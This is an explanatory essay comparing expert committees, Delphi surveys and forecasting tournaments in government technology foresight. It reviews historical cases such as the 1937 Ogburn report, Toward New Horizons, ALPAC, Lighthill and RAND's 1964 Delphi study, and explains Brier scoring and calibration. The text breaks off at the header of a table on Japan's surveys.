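# Expert Committees, Delphi Surveys and Forecasting Tournaments in Government Technology Foresight

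## What governments ask forecasters, and how an answer can be checked

Technology foresight is the attempt to judge, usually for a government, how science and technology will develop. Ministries use it to decide which research to fund or which laws they may soon need. An official effort of this kind, called a foresight exercise, often produces a technology forecast. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines a technology forecast as a prediction of the invention, timing, performance or spread of a useful machine, material, technique or process.

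Governments get such judgements in three main ways. An eminent committee is a small group whose members are chosen by reputation, office or nomination, and who deliberate and issue an agreed text. In 1945 a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán wrote *Toward New Horizons* for the US Army Air Forces, which the National Research Council regards as arguably the start of modern technology forecasting. A Delphi survey is a questionnaire that experts answer anonymously in two or more rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's earlier answers. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that served the US Air Force, invented the method in the 1950s, according to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of an online forecasting textbook. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities on questions with checkable answers, and the organisers score them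 once the outcomes are known. The top scorers are called superforecasters, whatever their knowledge of the subject.

### One question, three answers

A science ministry deciding whether to pay for automated laboratories might ask when AI systems will direct most of the experiments in the country's public laboratories. Governments do ask experts questions like this. The topics in Japan's 2025 Delphi survey included an AI that can form a hypothesis and then test and prove it, and a general-purpose AI at least as good as experts (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025, *Trends in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*).

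Here is what each method might return. All three answers are invented.

- The committee writes: "AI will take on a growing share of laboratory work over the coming decade, though human judgement is likely to remain essential. The ministry should invest in automated facilities and in training."
- The Delphi survey gives a median year of 2034, with the middle half of the answers falling between 2031 and 2040.
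- The tournament gives a 35% probability that it will happen by 31 December 2031, under a written rule that fixes what "it" is.

In 2035 the committee's members will be able to say they were right almost whatever has happened. "A growing share" could mean 15% of experiments or 90%. Human judgement is "essential" if a researcher picks every experiment, and arguably also if she only signs the safety form. But the committee's answer is the only one that includes advice, and the National Research Council would give that a lot of weight. It argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads people to make better decisions than they would have made without it, and that accuracy is desirable but not strictly required. This argument has some merit, but nobody can apply the test without knowing what the ministry would have done without the forecast, and that is unknown. A government choosing between forecasters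 can at least count how often each was right.

A Delphi answer is harder to check than it looks. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes the year that Japan's surveys report as the midpoint of the answers, sorted from early to late. So "2034" means that half the panel named that year or an earlier one. No one on the panel has said how probable the event is by 2034 or any other date. The range from 2031 to 2040 measures how much the experts disagree with each other, not how unsure each of them is. If a hundred people all guessed 2034 with little confidence, the range would still be very narrow. In the Japanese form described in NISTEP's *On the Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2019), respondents choose a five-year band, "will not be realised" or "don't know", and a median year alone doesn't show how many chose the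 last two.

The tournament's 35% is a dated claim about the world. It contains the least information of the three answers, because it gives no reasons or recommendation and doesn't cover the years after 2031. Neither outcome would refute it, since events with a 35% chance happen about a third of the time. We can judge the forecasters' skill only by comparing many such forecasts with what happened.

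### Who answers, how they answer, and how the answers become one

Organisers make three separate choices, which a simple contrast between prestige and structure conflates. Selection is the choice of who answers, whether office-holders, domain experts (people picked for their knowledge of the subject), superforecasters or anyone who volunteers. Elicitation is how the organiser collects their judgements, which may be through open discussion, a private questionnaire or repeated anonymous rounds. Combination is how many judgements are turned into one, for example by negotiating over a draft or taking a median. From here on, structured elicitation means any procedure that collects separate judgements under fixed rules and combines them by a stated method, whoever the participants are.

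A ministry can therefore vary one choice and keep the others fixed. It could select forecasters for prestige but keep the rest of the process structured, by giving five Nobel laureates the same questions, having each write down probabilities in private, and taking the median. Or it could seat five superforecasters around a table and ask them to agree on a paragraph. They would then face the problems that the National Research Council finds in group forecasts: a dominant member who sways the others by force of personality, discussion of irrelevant information, and groupthink. These problems come from the open meeting, and a good forecasting record does not obviously protect against them.

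Real exercises also vary elicitation and selection independently. OTexts describes a variant of Delphi called "estimate-talk-estimate", which changes only the elicitation: experts still submit their numbers anonymously but talk to each other between rounds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey project on the future of AI, varies the selection. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public over the same few weeks, so that any gap between the groups reflects who they are and not a difference in method.

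The method used to combine forecasts matters more than it seems to. Suppose five people give probabilities of 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 10% and the mean is 21%. If one office reports the median and another reports the mean, a minister may well conclude that two panels disagree, even though both offices consulted the same five people.

Lawmakers can settle the first choice in great detail and leave the other two open. A US defence law of December 2025, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), names thirteen offices whose holders must sit on a new Pentagon committee, from the Deputy Secretary of Defense down. The committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of AI "across multiple time horizons", meet at least every three months, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.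 The section does not specify how members should express a forecast or combine their views, and it does not require dates or probabilities.

### Resolution criteria

Marking a forecast right or wrong requires a resolution criterion, a written rule for deciding whether the event has happened. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which describes an environment for training and testing AI forecasting systems, divides the criterion into the exact event, the source of the measurement, and the date for settling the question.

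A forecast without those parts cannot be scored. Suppose the ministry's advisers had said, "By the early 2030s AI will have taken over laboratory research." In 2032 AI systems schedule and run nearly all routine assays in the public laboratories, while researchers still pick the diseases and materials to work on. One official calls the forecast correct because machines now direct most experiments. Another calls it wrong because people still decide what to research. Both readings fit the wording, since the advisers did not specify what "taken over" meant, and no further evidence about laboratories will settle the disagreement.

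A version that can be scored would read more like this: "Yes, if the national statistics office's research survey for 2031 reports that AI systems chose and scheduled at least half of experimental runs in public laboratories, with no researcher approving each run." This wording is clumsier, and it needs a fallback source because the statistics office may drop the survey. A more serious problem is that half of all runs might be trivial, so the answer could be "yes" in a year when little of interest to the ministry had changed. Making a question precise enough to check can move it away from what the client wanted to know. The usual remedy is to ask several narrow questions around the broad one, which takes more work than writing a paragraph.

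This problem is acute for the Pentagon committee. Its remit centers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that the statute leaves undefined, as Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, notes. Lawfare gives the common understanding of AGI as highly advanced AI that could automate most job functions that now require human thinking. That would not work as a resolution criterion either, because it doesn't specify which jobs, what standard of work, or whether "could" means in a test or in an office.

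### The Brier score

Given a criterion, a probability forecast can have a number for its accuracy. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 25%, and the event happens. The first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56. Both scores are poor, but the second is clearly better. If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.06, a small advantage to the first. Over many such questions, the 25% forecaster scores better if events of this kind happen more than 17.5% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

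The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing systems tempted forecasters to hedge or play the system, and so to announce something other than what they expected. His score removes the temptation. Say that a forecaster privately believes an event has probability q and announces p. Her expected score is

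q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She cannot change the last term. The first term is zero only when she announces what she believes (p = q). If she believes 70% but announces 100% to sound decisive, her expected score rises from 0.21 to 0.30.

### Baselines and calibration

A Brier score means little by itself. Anyone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, points out, so a score worse than that is a bad sign. Most subjects allow a stiffer test. A baseline is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that a forecaster ought to beat. In Brier's own example it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who could not tell one occasion from another would do best to say 30% every time, and would score 0.21. The actual forecasts scored about 0.10. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and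 "no rain", so the figures in his paper are twice these.)

Comparisons between forecasters who answered different questions can easily mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 100 questions, half about coin tosses and half about rare events that happen 5% of the time. Forecasting the base rates gives a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.25 on the first half and 0.0475 on the second, or about 0.149 overall. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no edge on the coin tosses only lowers the overall score to 0.125. By the same arithmetic, a forecaster who uses the base rate for the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score to 0.20 does slightly better, at 0.124. The overall score is therefore a poor guide for a government that worries mainly about rare and serious events.

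To keep forecasters from looking good by answering only easy questions, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adjusts each score for the question's difficulty, measured by how badly a prediction market did on it. This requires a market price or some other estimate of difficulty, which a ministry asking about its own laboratories will not have unless it pays for one.

Calibration is a different property. It is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. Of all the things a forecaster called 30% likely, about 30% should happen. Brier checked a series of 85 rain forecasts this way. It rained half the time when the forecasters had given a chance of 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they had given less than 20%. They could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but their high probabilities were far too high, and a user who knew this could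 adjust them downward. Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being useful. A forecaster who says 30% every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Measuring calibration also requires many forecasts, so it can't be done for a committee that issues one judgement a decade. The same problem applies to everyone who forecasts AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a one-time event that has not occurred has no resolved forecasts, and that people who are well calibrated on short, well-specified questions may be poorly calibrated on long, fuzzy ones. Scores on nearer questions are the best available evidence about AGI forecasters, but they are indirect.

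### Why a realisation rate does not measure accuracy

Delphi surveys that ask for years instead of probabilities need a different measure. The common one, used in Japan's surveys for instance, is the realisation rate: the share of forecast developments that have happened by a later check, on time or not. Suppose a panel forecasts in 1980 that a development will arrive in 2000, and it arrives in 2015. An assessor who checks in 2010 marks the forecast as a failure, but one who checks in 2020 marks it as realised, with no record that it was fifteen years late. The rate therefore tends to rise over time, although nobody's foresight has improved. Yokoo reports that the assessors of the Japanese surveys did not compare expected with actual years, because it can be hard to say exactly when something was realised. That is a fair reason, but the rate still doesn't measure how accurate the forecast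 years were.

The choice of topics can also inflate the realisation rate. If a panel lists twenty improvements already well along in development and eighteen arrive, its rate is 90%. If a second panel lists twenty uncertain breakthroughs and eight arrive, each within two years of the forecast date, its rate is only 40%, but a ministry would have learned far more from it. Neither rate counts developments missing from the panel's list.

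Measuring the error in years is better, but it can't give a final error for developments that haven't happened yet. Suppose a panel expected three developments in 2000, and by 2020 one has arrived in 1998, one in 2015 and one not at all. The average miss for the two arrivals is eight and a half years, but that average leaves out the third, which is already at least twenty years late. Asking for a probability at each of several dates avoids this problem. Someone who gave the 2015 arrival an 80% chance of happening by 2000 gets a Brier score of 0.64 for that date, and the score stays the same however late the forecast is checked.

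The result of a check also depends on what counts as realised. The Japanese assessors include partial realisation, and the scheme in the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) uses that category for topics that were unclearly defined but had come about to some degree. According to the institute's earlier *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), topics about widespread use are especially likely to be put in this category, because they depend on social conditions and are hard to judge. The ministry's laboratory question is about widespread use, so if the ministry's experts left the wording vague, a later assessor could easily record the forecast as a success.

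## The case for eminent committees, and their record

The eminent committee is the oldest of the three methods. Its defenders think a dozen well-chosen people who meet for a year can do things a questionnaire can't. *Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn, 1988), a history of the US Air Force's technology forecasts, describes the model that Theodore von Kármán set in 1945. The committee's members were senior academic scientists from outside the service, experienced enough to be "informed generalists". They had time to reflect and an obligation to relate the science to what the air force needed and could build.

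Eminent experts know about unpublished work because they referee their rivals' papers and hear about failed experiments. A government can give secret clearance to a dozen of them far more easily than to five hundred survey respondents. A committee can also weigh conflicting evidence by questioning witnesses or paying for tests, whereas survey respondents answer from what they already know.

A committee can also tell its client that the question is wrong. In the 1960s three US agencies wanted advice on research into machine translation, the use of computers to translate text. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) responded with *Language and Machines* (1966). Besides asking how well the machines worked, the committee asked whether the government was short of translators. It found about 500 translators looking for work through the US Employment Service, whose Washington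 office had no requests for a full-time translator. A forecaster who only gave a date for working machine translation would not have told the agencies that.

Eminent committees also carry authority with political leaders. Time's *Whither Technology?* reports that in 1937 President Roosevelt took a 450,000-word technology forecast on a weekend cruise down the Potomac and approved its publication. A president would probably not give a table of median forecasts the same attention.

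### From appointment to agreed text

ALPAC's papers document the usual steps well. In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, also acting for the Defense Department and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee. The Academy formed one under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, and it first met in April 1964. The members heard from translators, researchers and companies. They sent a questionnaire to 45 information offices and got 25 replies, and one member set up an experiment on measuring translation quality. Pierce submitted the report in August 1965 and wrote in the accompanying letter that the evidence had "led us all to the same conclusions".

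Committees usually reach this kind of agreement by adjusting the wording. Someone, often the chair or a staff member, writes a draft. The others object to particular sentences, and the drafter changes them until nobody refuses to sign.

The last step is review by a second committee. The Academy's reviewers read ALPAC's report in March 1966 and feared that officials who read it on its own would stop funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as well as machine translation. They asked Pierce to describe what computational linguistics needed, and the Academy printed his answer at the front of the report. The report came out in November 1966, three years after the request.

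### *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937)

A subcommittee of the National Resources Committee, a New Deal planning body, wrote the forecast that Roosevelt took on his cruise. Its director was William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. The National Academy of Sciences and two other scholarly councils nominated the members of the parent science committee. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), a study of Ogburn's ideas, calls the result the first exercise in technological forecasting, which gives it a better claim to the title than von Kármán's report eight years later. The subcommittee's forecast covered inventions that might affect American life over the next 10 to 25 years, up to 1962.

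Ogburn thought this was possible because inventions spread slowly. For nineteen inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913, an average of 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use. Commercial success took another 14 years and important use another 12, for a total of 50. If that pattern held, anything that would matter by 1962 already existed in 1937, at least as a working model, and a committee could find it by surveying existing inventions.

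The committee picked thirteen inventions for planners to study immediately. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper summary of the time, lists them: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, cotton-like and wool-like fibres made from cellulose, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses, television, facsimile transmission, the car trailer, petrol from coal, steep-flight aircraft and "tray agriculture" (growing crops without soil).

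There is no agreed count of the report's hits and misses, but by a rough marking against 1962, six of the thirteen inventions on this list were clear successes: the cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, synthetic rubber and television. Four are arguable. Artificial fibres took over much of the clothing market, but the most successful new ones came from petrochemicals, not cellulose. Trailers and prefabricated houses sold but did not become the normal way to live, and steep-flight aircraft arrived as the helicopter, which had only specialized uses. The other three were misses. Facsimile did not become widespread until the 1980s, and neither coal petrol nor tray agriculture amounted to much in the United States. A strict count is therefore six out of thirteen and a generous one is ten. Both counts treat the list as a set of forecasts, although the committee had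 said only that these inventions deserved attention.

The committee did its best work on the consequences of new technology. It asked whether the cotton picker would send the South's surplus farm labour to northern and western cities, and warned that the effect on Black Americans might be catastrophic. Over the following decades, machines took over the harvest and millions of Black southerners moved north and west, though the picker was only one of the causes. The committee's forecast about air conditioning was too vague to be proved wrong. As the newspaper reported it, the new cooling equipment "may or may not within the next generation affect southern cities".

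The report is now better known for its omissions, which critics usually list as nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, the jet engine and the electronic computer. Some are easier to excuse than others. Nobody knowingly split the uranium nucleus until the end of 1938, so nuclear power was close to unforeseeable. Radar was secret, so a public report could not have included much about it even if a committee member had known. But Alexander Fleming had published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, and Frank Whittle had patented a jet engine in the early 1930s. By Ogburn's averages, neither should have mattered much before the 1970s. War spending cut the lag to about a decade, and the committee could not have learned from an average of 50 years how short the shortest lags could be.

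### *Toward New Horizons* (1945)

Von Kármán's group had advantages that Ogburn's lacked. General Henry Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, asked for the study in September 1944. Gorn (1994) reports in *Prophecy Fulfilled* that von Kármán, a leading aerodynamicist at the California Institute of Technology, chose the members himself. He enlisted about three dozen (33 according to the earlier history). Many came from his own institute or from the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and one was his former student. A few came from industry, over the objections of some air force officials.

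In May 1945 von Kármán reached a secret German research institute near Braunschweig, just after American troops had found it. The Americans collected about three million documents there, including crucial material on swept-wing aircraft and ejection seats. Two of his colleagues met more than 400 engineers and technicians from the Peenemünde rocket centre, where the designers had finished drawings for a two-stage rocket with a range of about 3,000 miles. A questionnaire could not have gathered this information, and it is the best evidence in the four cases for the claim that committees know what others don't.

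The writing was less collective than one might expect from a committee. Twenty-five authors produced 32 separate monographs. Von Kármán wrote the summary volume largely alone in a Paris hotel, while his deputy edited from Washington. Arnold received it on 15 December 1945. The main forecasts in that volume and in an interim report of August 1945 had the following outcomes.

| Forecast | What happened |
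|---|---|
| Aircraft will fly far faster than sound | The Bell X-1 passed the speed of sound in October 1947, and much faster aircraft followed |
| Unmanned weapons will reach targets several thousand miles away | The first intercontinental missile flew in 1957 |
| The long-range missiles will have wings | The missiles that mattered had none; the US cancelled or soon retired its winged ones |
| Target-seeking missiles will perfect the defence against the aircraft of 1945 | Guided anti-aircraft missiles entered service in the 1950s |
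| Navigation, landing and bombing will not depend on the weather | Largely true, over several decades |
| Nuclear engines could keep aircraft flying over immense distances | The US ended its programme in 1961, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power |

This is a good record, especially on missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward New Horizons*, a memorial tribute to von Kármán, credits the group with seeing that an intercontinental missile was feasible when other scientists dismissed the idea. One of those scientists was Vannevar Bush, who had run America's wartime research. In the month Arnold received the report, Bush told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was a very long way off. If Arnold had asked Bush, he would have got the opposite forecast from a man at least as eminent.

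Von Kármán's forecasts deserve somewhat less credit than they have received, though. The interim report's prediction that small amounts of explosive would destroy several square miles is dated 22 August 1945, sixteen days after Hiroshima. More importantly, von Kármán was advising the organisation that would build the things he forecast. He asked for a ten-year programme aimed at supersonic flight and pilotless aircraft, with a matching budget, and the postwar air force backed his suggestions and made them part of its structure, as a study from Air University recounts. Gorn credits the report with hastening the first intercontinental missile programme. If a forecast helps to bring about what it predicts, its success is poor evidence of foresight, though it may still be excellent advice. The members were also somewhat less disinterested than the model requires, since von Kármán and his colleagues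 had founded a rocket-engine company in 1942.

The official histories do not count how many predictions proved right or wrong. Gorn judges the air force's five big forecasts between 1945 and 1986 by whether they kept to their purpose, how much influence they had, what new projects they started and how they affected research budgets. He concludes that none was a complete success by those standards, and that *Toward New Horizons* was one of the two best. Von Kármán also directed its sequel, in 1957 and 1958, with hundreds of academic scientists. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik between the two summer sessions, the air force suddenly wanted a forecast about space instead, and the study had very little effect.

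### ALPAC and machine translation (1966)

Pierce's committee was small and well informed. The other members who signed its report were a psychologist, a linguist and three specialists in computing and language, two of whom had worked on machine translation. The committee defined machine translation strictly, as producing a useful translation from source text with no human translator or editor. By that definition, it wrote, computers had not yet translated any general scientific writing, and no such translation was "in immediate prospect".

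The committee's judgement of the machine translation of its day was sound. After eight years of work, a Georgetown University project had to bring in human editors to produce useful output. The edited translations cost more than ordinary human ones and took slightly longer. The committee also cited a reading test on Russian documents. In physics, readers of the raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing reduced the comprehension gap to 13%.

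The forecast is harder to judge because "immediate" has no date attached. If it meant five or ten years, the committee was right, since machine translation of general text remained poor for decades without human editing. Many readers took it to mean something much stronger, a misreading the reviewers had foreseen but could not prevent. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and gave the public and other scientists the message that machine translation was hopeless, so that an interest in it became almost shameful. (His general history of the field, *Machine Translation*, says most research funding was lost for a decade.) Research revived in the 1980s with new approaches, and people now use machine translation every day for text of every kind, so the stronger reading was wrong. But the committee never wrote that machine translation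 was impossible, and Pierce, in an added statement, asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics.

We also can't know how soon machine translation would have improved if funding had continued. The air force made von Kármán's forecasts more likely to come true by funding the technologies he described, and the agencies may have done the same for ALPAC's by ending their support for the research.

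Judged on its own terms, the committee went wrong about demand. It was puzzled that anyone would spend large sums to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry" of fewer than 5,000 people. It had evidence that requests for one subsidised translation programme ran at five times what the programme could supply, but set this aside because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". The committee used that observation only to argue that the existing supply of translators was adequate, but it fairly describes what happened once websites began to offer free translation in the late 1990s.

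### Lighthill and artificial intelligence (1973)

Sir James Lighthill, rather than a committee, wrote the British report that is usually discussed alongside ALPAC. The Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's university science, wanted an eminent outsider with no stake in artificial intelligence to survey the field. It chose Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who was famous for his work on fluids. He read the literature, talked and wrote to researchers, and produced a short personal assessment.

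Lighthill divided the field into three parts. The first was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or control a factory. The second used computers to study the brain. The third, which tried to build robots and general-purpose intelligent programs, was supposed to link the other two. He thought the first two were worthwhile, if disappointing, and the third a failure. His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. A program that has ten options at each step must consider a thousand sequences to look three steps ahead and ten billion to look ten steps ahead, so methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones.

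Lighthill's description of the programs of 1973 was largely fair. They worked mainly in miniature worlds, and faster computers alone were not going to fix that. He expected the field to split, with automation and brain research each joining its neighbouring sciences and little of value left between them. That looked reasonable for perhaps fifteen or twenty years, while the commercial successes were narrow systems built on human expertise. It looks badly wrong now that a single general-purpose model can translate, write software and hold a conversation. The combinatorial explosion was real, but Lighthill treated it as a limit on the whole field, when it was a limit on programs that search without having learned where to look. The report makes too few dated claims for anyone to measure its accuracy.

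The council cut its support, and for about a decade British research on AI survived at only a few universities, until a new government computing programme brought money back in 1983. Lighthill's share of the responsibility is uncertain, because the main group, at Edinburgh, was already quarrelling internally. His report served its readers better than ALPAC's in one respect, because the council published it with replies from researchers, some of whom disagreed sharply. An official who read the whole booklet could see that the experts were divided.

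### How able members can produce a bad forecast

One fault of open meetings is that members defer to rank. The committee member with the most recent laboratory experience is often the most junior, and correcting the chair may mean contradicting someone who will later review her grant application. Some of von Kármán's members disliked the title *Toward New Horizons*, but it stayed because he was too tired to debate it. Disputes about matters of substance, such as missile range, can end the same way.

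Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. Suppose five committee members would privately date a development to 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040 and 2050, giving a median of 2035. If the chair, who believes 2050, speaks first and each of the others moves halfway towards that date, the median becomes 2042 or 2043, although nobody has offered any evidence. The range of answers also halves, from 20 years to 10, which a minister could easily take as a sign of confidence. Experimenters have tried to measure how much such effects harm group judgement by comparing meetings with Delphi groups.

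Shared training does its damage before anyone speaks. If members learned the subject in the same few departments, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more of them helps very little. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With twelve members and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8, so the client gets the equivalent of fewer than two independent opinions. A chair who recruits from his own institute, as von Kármán did, raises the risk of correlated errors even when every recruit is excellent.

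The last fault is imprecise wording, which can hide disagreement. A member who gives an event a 10% chance and one who gives it 70% can both sign a sentence that calls it "a serious possibility", and the reader can't tell that they disagreed, or by how much. "May or may not" is an extreme case. ALPAC's members did agree, and their wording was firm, but they gave no probability or date to show readers how far the agreement reached.

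### Are the failures a fair sample?

Defenders reply that the committees people remember are unrepresentative, because a panel that dismissed something that later changed the world makes a better story than one that correctly advised against a useless project. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post about old predictions, makes the more general point that anyone who picks past forecasts unsystematically risks choosing those that were right or spectacularly wrong.

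This is a good objection, and it applies to the four cases here, which are famous. There must be hundreds of committee reports that nobody has ever checked. But the objection rules out the successes as evidence too. *Toward New Horizons* is well documented partly because the air force was proud of it and paid historians to write about it.

A fairer test would check every forecast in a large collection. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, comes closer to that than any of the single cases. He compared Americans' predictions from those fifty years with what had happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself, which makes the 1937 committee's questions about the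 cotton picker look exceptional. But Wise sampled predictions in general rather than committee reports, so his results can't settle whether deliberation makes experts better or worse forecasters. So far nobody has shown that committees are good or bad at forecasting, and a government that pays for a forecast might reasonably expect their defenders to provide the evidence.

### What the National Academies committee proposed in 2010

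In its 2010 report on disruptive technologies, the National Research Council, the operating arm of the Academy that appointed ALPAC, was wary of relying on a few people. A forecast from a single expert, sometimes called a "genius forecast", depends heavily on the individual and is especially open to bias. By this standard, Lighthill's survey was the riskiest of the four designs. Adding experts reduces bias and improves balance, but it also introduces the distortions of an open meeting.

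Its advice on choosing people also weakens the case for eminent committees. Organisers should look for demonstrated knowledge of the subject, across several disciplines and cultures, and remember that some of the best experts may not have well-advertised credentials. They should also use more than one method, for example by comparing a panel's opinion with an extrapolation of past trends to see whether the two disagree. The council wanted the officials who would use the forecast to help make it, so that they would know its assumptions.

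The council proposed replacing the occasional major report with a persistent system that keeps collecting forecasts and revises them as the data change. The air force had commissioned a major forecast roughly once a decade, so an official in 1955 who wanted to know whether the group still believed in nuclear-powered aircraft could consult only the 1945 text. The council thought Delphi surveys well suited to a persistent system because organisers can run them quickly and cheaply, without a meeting, and repeat them regularly. But it thought they shared some of the committee's faults. Delphi organisers also aim at consensus, and some researchers believe that they suppress valuable information to get it.

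## The case for Delphi surveys, and their record

A Delphi survey collects experts' judgments without a meeting. Nobody speaks first, nobody knows which answer came from the most senior person, and respondents can change their minds without anyone noticing. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, argue that Delphi could replace most face-to-face meetings, apart from those for negotiating or selling. They think 5 to 20 experts are enough. The experts write down their reasons, so the client can see why they disagree. Unlike a betting market, Delphi can handle questions that can never be settled. But Green and colleagues admit that if the panelists are misinformed, Delphi, like a meeting, will "add only confidence to their ignorance".

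### The 1964 RAND study, step by step

Helmer, one of the method's inventors, and Gordon ran an early and unusually well-documented Delphi survey at RAND, described in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). They asked six panels about scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war and weapons, up to 50 years ahead. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart.

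In the first questionnaire, the science panel listed inventions and breakthroughs it considered both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. An open question like this keeps the organisers from limiting the forecast to their own ideas. The answers were condensed into 49 items.

In the second round, each expert gave the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods. They did this before seeing anyone else's numbers, so they could not anchor on a colleague's guess. Gordon and Helmer then worked out the year by which each expert gave the item a 50% chance of arriving, and took the median and the middle half of those years. A mean would not have worked because some experts answered "never". This median is more informative than the one in Japan's surveys, where nobody gives a probability.

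In the third round, the organisers gave the panel feedback on how far it agreed on each item. They asked anyone with an unusually early or late date to explain it, since an outlier may know something the others don't. They also reworded some items, because experts who seem to disagree may only have read the question differently. In the fourth round, the panel saw the majority view alongside the minority's reasons and answered again.

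One item was the correction of hereditary defects by altering genes. The median predicted date was 1993 at first, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 1982 to 2033. In the third round the median moved to 2000. A minority objected that it would take longer or never happen, because doctors would have to treat an embryo they couldn't reach. After the panel read this objection, the median stayed at 2000 and the range narrowed to 1990 to 2010. Across all the repeated questions, the final range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first.

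The ranges were still wide, which is to the method's credit, because an agreed committee text would not have shown readers how much the experts disagreed or how unsure they were. If the median was x years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from two-thirds of x to five-thirds of x, so a median of 2000 came with a range of about 1988 to 2024. The year by which the experts were 90% confident was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year to which they gave even odds.

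### How the 1964 forecasts turned out

The forecasts in this table are clear enough to check against what happened. They are a selection, so the number that came true doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole study.

| Forecast | Panel's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969 |
| Automated language translators | Early 1970s | Useful ones came decades later |
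| A permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | None exists |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | Not by 2000, the late end of the panel's range |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | The 2020s |
| Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 | Has not happened |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Has not happened |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | Doctors in Paris reported the first clear success in 2000 |
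| A world population of 5.1 billion | 2000 | About 6.1 billion |

The forecast about genes is remarkable, but most of the dates were far too early. The space panel agreed most closely about the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable that its members expected to keep. These experts knew the plans well, but the plans depended on budgets that politicians cut after the Moon landings. The forecast about translators also counts against Delphi, because ALPAC, a committee that met in person, got that question right two years later.

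A simple extrapolation would have predicted population better than the experts did. Gordon and Helmer noticed at the time that their panel's forecast was well below an extrapolation of past growth. Someone who assumed that population would keep growing by 2% a year, roughly the rate of the early 1960s, would have forecast 6.4 billion people for 2000 and missed by 0.3 billion, while the panel missed by a billion.

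### Japan's national surveys

According to Cuhls and colleagues, Delphi surveys were then forgotten in most countries. Japan was the first to make them a regular national exercise, and has run one about every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which belongs to the science ministry, has run the surveys since the fifth. For the twelfth, in 2024, NISTEP's *Request for Cooperation in the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024) invited researchers to judge about 836 possible developments, or "topics", up to 2055. Respondents rated each topic's importance and Japan's international position in it, and said when they expected the development to happen and what Japan should do to bring it about.

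Japan's organisers set the topics before they survey the experts. For the eleventh survey, according to MEXT, the science ministry, a steering group of 11 and subcommittees with 74 members wrote and selected the 702 topics. NISTEP's *Overview of the 11th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* reports that about 5,300 experts then answered. A committee therefore still decides what the experts may forecast, and respondents can't add a technology that it overlooks.

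Official assessors have checked the first five surveys, about twenty years after each one. This table combines their verdicts, as charted by the Institute for Future Engineering, with survey sizes from Yokoo.

| Survey | Topics | Responses | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
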